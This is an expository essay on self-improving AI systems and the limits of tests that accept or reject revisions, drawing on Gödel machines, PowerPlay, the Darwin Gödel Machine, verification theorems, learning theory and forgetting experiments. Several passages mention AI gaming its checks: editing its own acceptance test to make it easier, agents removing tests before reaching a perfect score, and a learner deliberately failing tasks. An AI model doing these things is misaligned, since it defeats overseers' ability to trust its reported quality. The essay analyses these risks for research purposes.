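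The machine must also ignore every improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber traces this to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine with limited time must also ignore improvements whose proofs take too long to find. For a coding assistant, even the axioms are a problem, because nobody can write down exactly which repairs customers will request next month or how a language model will respond to a new instruction.

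### Every earlier task must still be solved

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) uses a growing list of tasks instead of a utility function. The system invents its own tasks. It searches for a new task and a change to itself such that the current version can't solve the new task, but the changed version can and still solves every task on the list (per-task retention). The new task then joins the list. Each task has limits on time and storage, so solving an old task too slowly counts as failing it.

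Retesting takes more work as the list of tasks grows. If the n-th revision has to pass n tasks, 100 revisions take 5,050 test runs and 1,000 revisions take about 500,000. Schmidhuber suggests recording which parts of the program each task uses, then rerunning only the tasks that use a changed part. The system can also freeze every part that an old task uses and build new skills only from new parts, so that old tasks may not need retesting.

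Both shortcuts suit systems made of separate parts. The coding assistant's database script affects only the jobs that call it, so a change to the script requires few tests. An ordinary neural network uses nearly all its weights for every task, so a change to the weights may require rerunning every test. Schmidhuber also expects that inventing new tasks without forgetting old solutions will get harder over time. He therefore offers a weaker requirement, which lets the system lose parts of old solutions as long as its average performance on earlier tasks doesn't fall.

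When a task can't be repeated exactly, because the world has changed or chance affects the outcome, PowerPlay replays the recorded inputs and checks that the new version responds with the same actions. This often takes fewer resources than repeating the task, but it rejects any solution that acts differently, even one that works better.

### Tests and an archive of versions

Proving that a revision will help is impractical for systems built on language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool, which should help a coding agent but may confuse it if the tool suits a different setup. The paper's system tests its revisions instead. It starts with one simple coding agent, which has a frozen language model and two tools, and builds an archive of variants.

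In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores lower than its parent. Over 80 rounds, performance rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

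The best recorded score can't fall, because adding a version to the archive never removes the best one already there. If successive versions score 20, 35, 28, 40 and 31, the best so far goes 20, 35, 35, 40, 40, even though the third and fifth versions each score lower than the version just before. The archive also doesn't combine abilities in one version, so the version that scored 40 may fail tasks that the version that scored 35 solved. The best score may also be partly due to luck.

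Weak versions stay in the archive because their descendants sometimes perform well. Zhang and colleagues found that the system did worse when it kept no archive and always built on its most recent version. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole lines of descent are.

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the archive or the rule that picks parents. This restriction matters because a system that could edit its own acceptance test could pass by making the test easier.

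### How often a harmful revision gets through

A test that rejects 99% of harmful revisions can still let one through if the system revises itself many times. If the system proposes 100 harmful revisions and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

The test also becomes less trustworthy as helpful revisions become rarer. Suppose the system proposes 50 helpful revisions along with the 100 harmful ones, and the test accepts 40% of the helpful ones. On average, 20 helpful revisions and one harmful one get through. If the system is running out of improvements and proposes only five helpful revisions with the same 100 harmful ones, an average of two helpful revisions get through for each harmful one.

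Rejecting 99% of harmful revisions is also hard when the harm is small. If a system's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 1,000 test tasks has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points. If a developer tests the old and new versions on separate sets of 1,000 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about two points. Suppose a revision lowers true accuracy by one point, and the developer rejects only revisions that score significantly worse at the usual 5% level. The developer would catch the loss only about 12% of the time, and ten such revisions, if accepted, would lower accuracy by ten points.

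Running both versions on the same tasks makes a small loss easier to detect, because the tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. Suppose the revision loses 3% of tasks and gains 2%. Only about 50 results in 1,000 differ, and the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.7 points. The developer now catches the one-point loss about 41% of the time. Catching it 80% of the time takes about 3,100 tasks with pairing and about 26,000 for each version without it. Pairing helps less when results vary from run to run, because many results then differ by chance. Running each task several times reduces that noise.

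A developer can instead accept a revision only if the test rules out a loss of one point or more. Few harmful revisions would pass, but with the same 1,000 paired tasks the developer would also reject about 59% of revisions that cause no net loss. The holdout wrapper for classifiers got stuck on old models for a similar reason.

Reusing the same tasks creates another error. Suppose a system proposes 100 revisions that don't change its true accuracy and keeps the one with the best paired score. That revision will typically appear to gain about 1.8 points by luck alone, and only testing it on fresh tasks can reveal that the gain isn't real.

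### No automatic test accepts exactly the improvements

More tests reduce chance errors, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test can be right about every possible revision. Such a test would have to be both sound (accepting only real improvements) and complete (accepting all of them). The proof assumes that the test always finishes, that revisions are programs with no limit on running time, and that quality depends only on what a program does.

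Suppose a test V is both sound and complete, and the current version of the system scores 0. Suppose also that the proposed revision is a program that runs V on itself, then gives a wrong output if V accepts it and the right output if V rejects it. If V accepts the program, the program scores 0, so V has accepted something that isn't an improvement and is not sound. If V rejects the program, the program scores 1, so V has rejected a real improvement and is not complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a self-referring program exists.

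Moser and colleagues extend the result to a system that only has to find one improvement among a series of proposals. Randomizing the test doesn't help either. If a random test were right at least two thirds of the time on every revision, one could calculate its exact chance of accepting each revision and use it to build a perfect test, which can't exist. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for anyone to write the program that defeats it, but that program still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to human reviewers, but they also make mistakes. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their proof techniques are classical and that the basic theorem is close to one from 1953.

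A test can be sound or complete, but not both, and a developer who wants quality never to fall needs only soundness. A test that rejects every revision is sound. So is one that requires a valid proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, although Moser and colleagues show that any such test misses infinitely many real improvements. Their theorem therefore allows for a system that never gets worse, as long as its developer accepts missing some improvements.

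The system can also avoid this problem by limiting the test. If the test gives each program a fixed number of steps and considers a fixed number of proposals, the system can run them all and will find an improvement whenever there is one among them. The self-referring program can no longer defeat the test, because running the whole test inside itself takes longer than the time limit. But the guarantee now covers only what each version can do within that limit.

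Moser and colleagues show that a test with a time limit can hide large losses of ability. Suppose a system can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly for the time limit, so its test score is 0. Each revision makes one task fast enough and breaks another. After five revisions, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to five. Every revision passed the test, though none was designed to cheat. A coding assistant could decline in this way if its tests stop after ten minutes and it learns to abandon long repairs. They recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit.

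### A limited budget of mistakes

If some harmful revisions will get through, a developer may still hope to limit their total number over the system's whole life. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a system can do this and still keep improving. Let δₙ be the chance that the test accepts the n-th revision if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ, the true positive rate, the chance that it accepts the revision if it is safe. Scrivens requires

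Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

The first condition keeps the expected number of false acceptances finite, however long the system runs. The second means that the system never stops accepting revisions. Scrivens writes about safety, but the same mathematics applies if an "unsafe" revision is one that destroys an ability.

A constant error rate of 1% violates the first condition, because it keeps adding one expected mistake for every 100 harmful proposals. The test therefore has to get stricter over time, which means it also rejects more good revisions. Suppose the test gives each revision a score, and the scores of good and bad revisions follow bell curves whose centers are one standard deviation apart. A cutoff that accepts 1% of the bad revisions accepts 9.2% of the good ones, while a cutoff that accepts 0.01% of the bad ones accepts 0.33% of the good ones.

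Scrivens proves that if δₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, the expected number of good revisions accepted is finite too, so the system eventually stops improving. The proof uses a standard inequality,

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β can be close to 1. If δₙ is 1/n² and β is 3/4, for example, TPRₙ is at most C/n^1.5, and the sum of these terms is finite.

A schedule that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), can avoid this theorem's conclusion, but the number of good revisions the test can accept is still limited over any finite number of revisions. If one false acceptance is expected over a million revisions, the test can accept one bad revision in a million. In the bell-curve example, it then accepts at most about 87 good ones. Scrivens contrasts that figure with about 500,000 for a test based on proof, which never accepts a bad revision.

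That comparison assumes that the proof-based test accepts half of the good revisions. Scrivens's test starts from weights known to be safe by some margin m. If the system's behavior can change by at most L for each unit that the weights move, any move shorter than m/L is safe. For GPT-2, an early language model, the test accepted 35.2% of safe changes to a set of 147,456 added weights, but this relied on an estimate of L. With a proven value of L, the method handled at most 17,408 weights. These figures also don't measure how much each accepted revision improves the system, and such short moves may improve it very little.

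The theorem also assumes that the overlap between good and bad revisions doesn't shrink towards zero, but a developer can reduce it by running more tests. If every harmful revision lowers the success rate by at least a fixed amount, the distance between the two curves grows with the square root of the number of tests. Accepting half of the good revisions requires the curves to be 2.3 standard deviations apart if 1% of the bad ones may pass, and 4.8 if one in a million may pass. The stricter standard takes only about four times as many tests. The theorem is therefore a serious limit on a fixed test, but a much weaker one when the developer can keep adding tests, unless the losses are very small. In three systems that Scrivens measured, the curves were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart, so a fixed test there would be close to useless.

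### Experiments with systems that check themselves

Few experiments have studied acceptance tests over many revisions. Sahoo and colleagues tested their SAHOO framework on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful answering. Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, answered each task, then tried to improve its answer for up to 20 cycles. The framework stopped the revisions when quality leveled off, when the answer broke all its constraints, or when the model's drift or estimated risk of regression passed a threshold. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, and from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness.

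This is weak evidence about self-revising systems, because the model only reworked its answer to one task at a time through prompting, and its weights never changed. Sahoo and colleagues also did not run a comparison without the safeguards, so the extra attempts alone may explain the gains. Some of the figures are inconsistent. The paper reports 170 regressions, 117 of them in a single task, although no task ran for more than 20 cycles. It also reports that 27.5% of tasks converged in one place and 91.5% in another. SAHOO's developers tested it themselves, but they released their code and don't present SAHOO as a product.

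A more relevant study, *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026), compared three methods that repeatedly revise an agent's harness. The winning method, RELAI-VCL, rejects any revision that lets the agent solve new tasks but makes it fail tasks it could already solve. All three researchers work at RELAI.ai, and RELAI-VCL is the company's own method, so the company has a stake in the result.

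Each method started with the same agent, running on GPT-5.5, and had 200 practice runs to revise it for 12 hard tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. Each method then had another 200 runs with ten new tasks added. The researchers tested the agents on every task twice, so the table gives successful attempts out of 24 or 44.

| Method | First 12 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, before round two | All 22 tasks, after round two |
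|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 25 of 44 (56.8%) | 25 of 44 (56.8%) |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 (70.8%) | 24 of 44 (54.5%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |
| Meta-Harness | 16 of 24 (66.7%) | 30 of 44 (68.2%) | 26 of 44 (59.1%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 (79.2%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) | 34 of 44 (77.3%) |

RELAI-VCL led at every stage, but its final lead over GEPA was only two attempts. Meta-Harness got worse by four attempts in the second round. Wang and colleagues report that every revision it generated in that round did worse than the agent it already had. If so, keeping the old agent would have avoided the whole drop.

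The researchers conclude that gains built on one another only when the method prevented regressions. They also suggest that a rule against regressions steers the search away from narrow shortcuts. GEPA's instructions, for example, grew from five lines to 103 in the first round and included details of particular practice tasks. But the advantage on new tasks is doubtful, because Meta-Harness, which had no such rule, did at least as well as RELAI-VCL. Subtracting the first column from the second gives the results on the ten new tasks before any practice on them: 14 of 20 attempts for Meta-Harness, 13 for RELAI-VCL, ten for the unrevised agent and seven for GEPA. This assumes that the researchers used the same attempts at the first 12 tasks in both columns, which fits the 65% they report for RELAI-VCL on the new ones.

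Wang and colleagues didn't test RELAI-VCL with its rule switched off, and RELAI-VCL could change more parts of the agent than the other methods. The rule may well have helped, but we can't separate its effect from the effect of being able to change more parts.

### Software that agents build over several days

Software engineers use regression tests, which repeat old checks after each change, to stop new work from breaking old features. In *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tracked such tests in long projects built by AI agents. In their system, EvoX Genesis, short-lived agents work on separate copies of a project. A supervising agent reviews each change and its test results before accepting it, and later agents inherit the code, notes and tests. The model's weights stay fixed, so the software gains or loses abilities, not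 the model.

Over 1,019 sessions and 123 hours, agents in one project built a C compiler, which translates C programs into machine instructions. At one point the compiler handled 61 of 100 randomly generated test programs correctly. After repairs it handled 93, including all of the original 61, and the same 93 still passed after a later revision. So on these 100 programs, the compiler lost no earlier successes.

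In a project to draw web graphics, 39 of 1,184 test pages went from failing to passing between two versions, but five went from passing to failing. The total number of passing pages therefore rose by 34, even though the newer version did not preserve everything that had worked. The agents kept testing against the same list, so they could see the losses and repair them later. In the final version, all 1,184 pages passed. A rule that rejected any version with a regression would have blocked the intermediate version, including its 39 repairs.

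The tests can also be wrong, or change during the work. In another compiler project, an audit traced 190 of 275 failures to the way the tests handled the expected output. One group of agents continued from that compiler. Its test list shrank from 1,870 to 1,820, and its final version passed every remaining test. The project documented its reasons for removing tests, such as unsupported features, but a perfect score is weaker evidence when tests have been removed. A developer can guard against this by keeping a copy of the original tests that the agents can't edit.

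Huang and colleagues built the system they studied and ran each project only once. Their records show that agents can preserve tested behavior for days, but not how often agents fail to do so.

### What retesting costs and what it misses

Suppose the coding assistant revises itself ten times a day, and each revision has to pass 1,000 test jobs of five minutes each. The tests would take 833 hours of running time a day. The Darwin Gödel Machine shortens testing by trying each new agent on ten tasks first and running more only if it does well on those. This works well for finding good agents, but ten tasks are too few to detect the loss of a rare skill.

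Testing a random sample of jobs requires fewer tests per revision but takes longer to catch a loss. If the developer tests each revision on 100 of the 1,000 jobs, a broken job has a 10% chance of appearing in each sample and a 90% chance of appearing at least once within 22 revisions. The developer then has to find out which revision broke it. If they saved every version, they can run the job on the middle version, then on the middle of whichever half contains the change from success to failure, and so on. For 22 revisions, this takes about five tests if the job gives a consistent result.

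Retesting can't protect a job that isn't on the list. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 jobs at random from customers' real work, and a revision breaks none of them. The developer can then be 95% confident only that the revision breaks fewer than 300 in every 100,000 such jobs. A kind of job that makes up one in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in the test. The developer can add rare but important jobs by hand, such as closing the yearly accounts, but only if someone thinks of them. When a customer reports that the assistant now fails at something it used to do, the developer can confirm this by running the job on an earlier saved version, then add it to the list so that later revisions have to pass it.

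## Is it ever right to give up earlier knowledge?

It is sometimes right to give up earlier knowledge. A system should drop a belief that turns out to be false, and a learner that never abandons a right answer cannot solve some learning problems. But giving up knowledge doesn't require destroying the record of it. The coding assistant can stop acting on a note and still keep a dated copy in an archive that its harness doesn't normally load. Archiving makes many mistakes reversible, though it suits some reasons for giving up knowledge better than others.

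### False beliefs

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how a rational agent should change its beliefs, now known as AGM after their initials. It represents the agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything those sentences logically imply. The agent can change K in three ways.

- Expansion adds a sentence p and whatever follows from it. No belief goes.
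- Contraction removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply p.
- Revision adds p and keeps the whole set consistent.

Revision combines the other two. The agent first removes the opposite of p, then adds p:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Suppose the coding assistant believes that the payments service runs on server 4 and that every service on server 4 uses version 2 of a library. It therefore believes that the payments service uses version 2. A log then shows that the service uses version 3. To accept the log, the assistant has to give up either its belief that the service runs on server 4 or its belief that every service there uses version 2, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

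AGM's guiding idea is minimal change, or giving up no more than the new fact requires, so the belief about Sundays should stay. To choose between the other two beliefs, the assistant needs to rank them. If it read the service's location in today's configuration file but wrote the rule months ago, it should give up the rule. If it has no reason to prefer either belief, it gives up both under AGM's method.

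A requirement to keep every old belief would forbid all such revisions. Quality should depend on true answers instead, so losing a false belief is not in itself a loss. But dropping one can still lower quality, because false beliefs often support true answers. Suppose nine services run on server 4 and only the payments service has changed. The assistant's rule is now false, but it still gives the right version for the other eight. Deleting it would lose eight correct answers to fix one.

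Minimal change allows a better solution. K includes everything the rule implies, so it already contains the sentence "every service on server 4 except payments uses version 2". The log doesn't contradict that sentence, so the assistant can keep it.

Thórisson and Talbot (2018), in *Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models*, build this kind of narrowing into a learning system. When one of its models makes a wrong prediction, the system divides the situations in which it used that model into two groups, then keeps the old model for one group and writes a new one for the other. It tests new models in a separate set and puts a new model into use only if that model does better than the one it would replace. Thórisson and Talbot argue that knowledge then improves step by step without catastrophic forgetting. But a system can compare models only on situations it has met, and the first exception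 to a rule may mean that the whole rule is out of date. The payments service, for example, may just have been the first of the nine to get the new library.

An archive solves most of the remaining problem, because an assistant can use it to restore a belief it was wrong to drop. But the assistant shouldn't also restore beliefs it had good reason to drop. One of AGM's original principles, called recovery, requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything the agent believed before. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected with the example of a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son, and therefore a child. The reader discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. When a reliable source then reports that she did have a child, recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had a son, although the only evidence for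 a son is the novel. Rolling an assistant back to last week's notes has the same fault. A useful archive therefore records the assistant's reasons for holding each belief and for dropping it.

### Problems that require temporary loss

Children learning English often say "caught", switch to "catched" once they pick up the regular past tense, and later return to "caught". Psychologists call this pattern U-shaped learning. Carlucci and Case point out in *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning* that it seems to contradict the idea that learning is cumulative. Learning theorists have asked whether some problems make U-shaped learning unavoidable.

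*Classifying different criteria for learning algebraic structures* (Bazhenov, Cipriani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how that can happen. An endless queue has either a first person and no last, or a last person and no first. Its members appear one at a time, each in their place relative to the people already visible. A learner can eventually settle on the right answer in either case by guessing that the end that has stayed the same for longer is the real one.

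Some queues force every successful learner into a U-shape, in which it is right, then wrong, then right again about whether the queue has a first person. Newcomers appear at the back until the learner guesses that there is a first person, as it eventually must. They then appear at the front until it guesses the opposite, and from then on only at the back. The queue does have a first person, so the learner has to return to the answer it gave up. This happens even with perfect memory and unlimited computing power, so an archive would not have helped. Every finite part of the queue fits both answers, and a learner that never changed its answer would fail on queues with no first person.

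Most of the theory uses a model of language learning that E. Mark Gold proposed in 1967. A "language" here is a set of numbers. The learner receives all its members and nothing else, in any order, and after each one it outputs a program that generates its current guess. Researchers use several definitions of success:

- In explanatory learning, the learner eventually settles on one correct program.
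- In vacillatory learning, it eventually uses only correct programs, and keeps returning to at most b of them, where b is a fixed number.
- In behaviorally correct learning, it eventually outputs only correct programs, but it may keep switching to new ones forever.

*When Unlearning Helps* (Baliga, Case and colleagues, 2006) and *U-shaped learning may be necessary* (Carlucci, Case and colleagues, 2004) show when a ban on U-shapes reduces the range of problems that learners can solve. The table also gives the effect of a stricter rule, decisiveness, under which a learner may never return to a hypothesis it has abandoned, right or wrong.

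| Definition of success | Learner may not abandon a correct hypothesis | Learner may not return to any abandoned hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | No reduction | Reduction |
| Vacillatory, with b of 2 or more | Reduction | Reduction |
| Behaviorally correct | Reduction | Reduction |
| Explanatory, for functions instead of languages | No reduction | No reduction |

If a vacillatory learner never abandons a correct hypothesis, an explanatory learner, which must settle on a single program, can learn the same languages. The proof uses a second learner that always outputs the newest addition to the first one's list of programs. The list is finite, so the second learner settles on one program. That program is correct because the first learner, once it has a correct program, adds only correct ones. But some classes of languages can be learned only by keeping two or more programs in use,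 so a vacillatory learner can't learn them without U-shapes. Carlucci and colleagues also show that if a class needs only two programs, a learner can avoid U-shapes by switching programs forever. For some classes that need three, U-shapes are unavoidable even with endless switching.

In explanatory learning, the ban doesn't reduce what can be learned, but the learner in the proof complies by giving a deliberately wrong answer until the right one is permanent. Baliga and colleagues start from any successful learner and call one of its guesses stable if no further members of the guessed language would make the learner change it. They then build a new learner whose programs generate the guessed language only if the guess is stable. Otherwise, the program generates the set of all numbers, which is wrong for every language in the class. (They treat classes that include the set of all numbers separately.)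 A coding assistant could similarly avoid ever losing an ability by deliberately failing every task it might later forget how to do.

These rules apply to whole hypotheses. Monotone learning, which Berger, Böther and colleagues (2020) define as never removing a correct item from the learner's guess, is closer to per-task retention. Kötzing and Seidel (2020), in *Learning Languages in the Limit from Positive Information*, found that this rule reduces what learners with limited memory can learn. A simple example shows that it also reduces what learners with full memory can learn.

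Suppose the language contains every number from 0 upward except 3, and the learner always guesses that the smallest number it hasn't seen is the missing one. The numbers arrive in the order 1, 0, 2, 4 and so on. After seeing 1, the learner guesses that 0 is missing. After seeing 0 it guesses 2, and after seeing 2 it guesses 3, which is correct, and it keeps that guess from then on. The learner therefore never abandons a correct hypothesis, but its answer to whether 2 belongs to the language goes from right to wrong and back to right. Its three guesses contain two, two and zero errors, so aggregate monotonicity holds if every number counts equally, but per-task retention fails.

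No learner can avoid this on every such language. Suppose the learner has guessed that a is missing. We pick another number, b, that it hasn't seen, and show it every number except b until it guesses that b is missing. Then we pick another unseen number, c, and show it every number except c. The language includes b, which the learner correctly included in its first guess but left out of its second.

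These theorems may have little bearing on practice. They concern endless streams of data, and some of the problems that separate the definitions are highly artificial, such as sets that must contain the number of a program for themselves among their smallest members. Berger and colleagues studied the more ordinary case in which a program can decide what belongs to each language. They found that banning U-shapes there does not reduce what explanatory learners can learn, even if the ban also forbids replacing a correct program with an equivalent one. According to *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference* (2014), this stronger ban is also harmless for explanatory learners with full memory in general. Limiting memory changes these results only slightly. Case and Moelius (2008) show in *U-shaped, iterative, and iterative-with-counter learning* that the ordinary ban is harmless even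 if the learner remembers only its latest hypothesis, while Kötzing and Seidel show that the strong ban reduces what the memory-limited learners they study can learn.

The example with the missing number isn't artificial in this way, so temporary loss of single right answers is probably common. But the learner in that example never gave up a number it had seen, and it had been right about 2 only by luck. A developer who put only confirmed cases on the test list would not have blocked any of the learner's revisions. The theory is therefore a good argument against protecting every answer that happens to be right, but a much weaker one against protecting answers the system has good evidence for.

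### Better theories that explain less in places

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a new scientific theory can be better overall and still fail to explain something the old one explained. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss. In one of his examples, many 18th-century chemists believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and that every metal is a compound of phlogiston and some kind of earth. This explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, since all metals would contain phlogiston and ores would lack it.

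Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory gave a much better account of burning, including why metals gain weight when they burn. But it treated metals as separate elements and couldn't explain why they resemble one another. Physicists began to explain their common properties only around 1900, by electrons that move freely through metals. If per-task retention had applied to explanations, chemists would have had to reject the oxygen theory for more than a century, whereas a total score with sensible weights would have let them accept it.

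Critics doubt that anything worth keeping was lost. The phlogiston explanation was false, and chemists still knew that metals are shiny and easy to shape. Heinz Post, the philosopher who introduced the term "Kuhn loss" in 1971, argued that successful new theories preserve the well-confirmed part of the theories they replace. But Hasok Chang argues in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012) that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early and would have learned more by developing both theories for longer. Post's view seems right about observations and predictions, which are most of what a coding assistant needs. It is less convincing about explanations, because people often don't discover until much later which parts of an explanation were sound.

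Kuhn also claimed that the standards changed along with the theory. For much of the 19th century, chemists did not fault a theory for failing to explain such qualities. Cao and Yang (2026) make a similar argument about AI in *Beyond Fixed Representations*. Today's systems mostly work towards a standard that someone else supplies, such as a set of tests or a program that checks proofs. A system that invents a new concept may change how people should judge its answers, and much of the concept's value may lie in tasks that nobody could state without it. Cao and Yang call the difficulty of judging such a concept the verifier gap. They distinguish it from cases such as drug trials, in which the standard is clear but the result takes years.

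One way to measure a concept is by how much it shortens solutions. Across a family of tasks, it has to save more space than its definition takes up, and it should also make it possible to solve some tasks for the first time. Suppose a concept takes 20 lines to define and shortens each solution from 12 lines to nine. Over five known tasks, the total rises from 60 lines to 65, so an acceptance test based on those tasks would reject the concept. Over ten tasks, the total falls from 120 to 110. The concept reduces the total from the seventh task on, but a system that discards it after the fifth never gets that saving.

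This argument comes without experiments, and it supports keeping knowledge at least as much as giving it up. Cao and Yang recommend that AI systems keep apparently useless concepts long enough for a use to emerge. An archive can store these concepts, but someone has to keep trying them on new tasks to find out whether they are useful.

Changing standards are a more serious problem for any promise that quality never decreases. Suppose version A of a system is better by standard a, and version B is better by standard b. If each new version is judged by its own standard, the system can switch between A and B forever, and every switch will count as an improvement. The promise is well defined only if both versions are judged by the same standard. Developers can score both versions under both standards, as Pu and colleagues recommend when a grader changes. If the new version does better under both,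 there is no conflict. If it does better under only one, the archive shows what the change would give up, but people still have to decide which standard is right.

### Limited memory and computation

Even a system whose beliefs are all true may have to give some of them up, because the memory needed to keep everything can grow with every task. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an agent should aim to earn the highest possible average reward over an unlimited future, within a limit on computation, rather than to remember everything. By this measure, forgetting something that will never matter again is harmless.

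They show that a limited agent may need to keep overwriting its memory even when the world follows a fixed rule. The agent has to predict the next digit in a series of zeros and ones, where each digit differs from the one before with a fixed but unknown probability p. An agent with plenty of memory can learn p, but one with a single bit of memory does best to store the latest digit, replace it every time, and rely on its initial beliefs about p. Suppose there is a 60% chance that p is 0.1 and a 40% chance that it is 0.9. The agent with plenty of memory will eventually be right 90% of the time. The one-bit agent will be right only 58% of the time, but it can't do better by trying to remember more of the past.

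Kumar and colleagues also trained networks to classify handwritten digits. They shuffled the pixels and labels differently for each task, so that learning one task would be of little use for another. The first task returned after each of the others, which appeared only once. Two agents used replay, one with room for a million examples and the other with room for 1,000. The agent with the smaller memory soon forgot the tasks that never returned, while the other remembered them, but their average accuracy on the incoming data was about the same.

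This is partly because each agent stored a random sample of everything it had seen, and about half of that came from the returning task. So roughly 500 of the 1,000 places in memory would have gone to a task with only 400 different images, while up to 99 other tasks shared the rest. An agent with the small memory gave up mostly what it would never need again.

A third agent also had room for a million examples, but the researchers wiped its network and its memory after every task. When each task lasted 2,000 training steps, it did worse than an agent that they never wiped, but when each lasted 20,000, it did only slightly worse. If relearning a returning task takes 500 steps, for example, it takes up a quarter of a 2,000-step task but only 2.5% of a 20,000-step one. Forgetting does little harm when relearning is quick compared with how long the knowledge stays useful.

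The researchers then limited computation by shrinking the network's two middle layers from 1,000 units each to 100, 25 and finally ten. As the network got smaller, the wiped agent began to outperform the one that kept everything. With ten units per layer, the agent that kept everything became less accurate over time because its network lost plasticity.

Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?*, an article about this research, reports that systems with larger memories became less flexible under stricter computing limits. The experiment did not show this, because both agents compared could store a million examples. The difference was that the researchers regularly wiped one of them. The result is evidence that a very small network can benefit from a fresh start, but not that a smaller memory makes a system more flexible. The wiped agent also had an advantage that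 a real system would lack, because the researchers wiped it exactly when the task changed. Because they wiped everything, the comparison did not test selective forgetting.

The experiments have a more general weakness as an argument for forgetting, which is that the researchers decided in advance which task would return. A coding assistant that hasn't been asked to close the yearly accounts for 11 months can't conclude that nobody will ask again. Kumar and colleagues recognize that an agent needs to learn how long its information is likely to stay useful. Their example is a coin that always lands the same way, but that someone may secretly replace before each toss. If the chance of replacement is one in 1,000, learning how the coin lands is useful for about 1,000 tosses. If the coin is replaced almost every time, that knowledge is useless almost immediately. The assistant could record how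 long each kind of note has stayed correct, and keep a customer's coding conventions for longer than the status of a server.

Archiving old material only partly answers this argument. Disk space is cheap, so saving space is rarely a good reason to delete a script or a saved version. Limited computation is a better reason to keep old material out of daily use, because searching, replaying and retesting it take time. The experiment with the smallest networks also shows that stored examples can't make up for a network that is too small, since the agent that got worse had a million of them. A copy of the network saved at the end of the recurring task might have helped more. The agent could have loaded it whenever that task came back and started afresh on the others, provided it could tell which task it faced.

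In some cases the developer has to destroy the record too. If a customer asks a company to erase personal data, as European law often entitles people to do, the data isn't fully erased while a copy remains in the assistant's archive. A password that the assistant should never have saved also has to be deleted from the archive. The assistant may then fail jobs that it could do only with that information, and the developer should remove those jobs from the test list so that the failures don't block the deletion.
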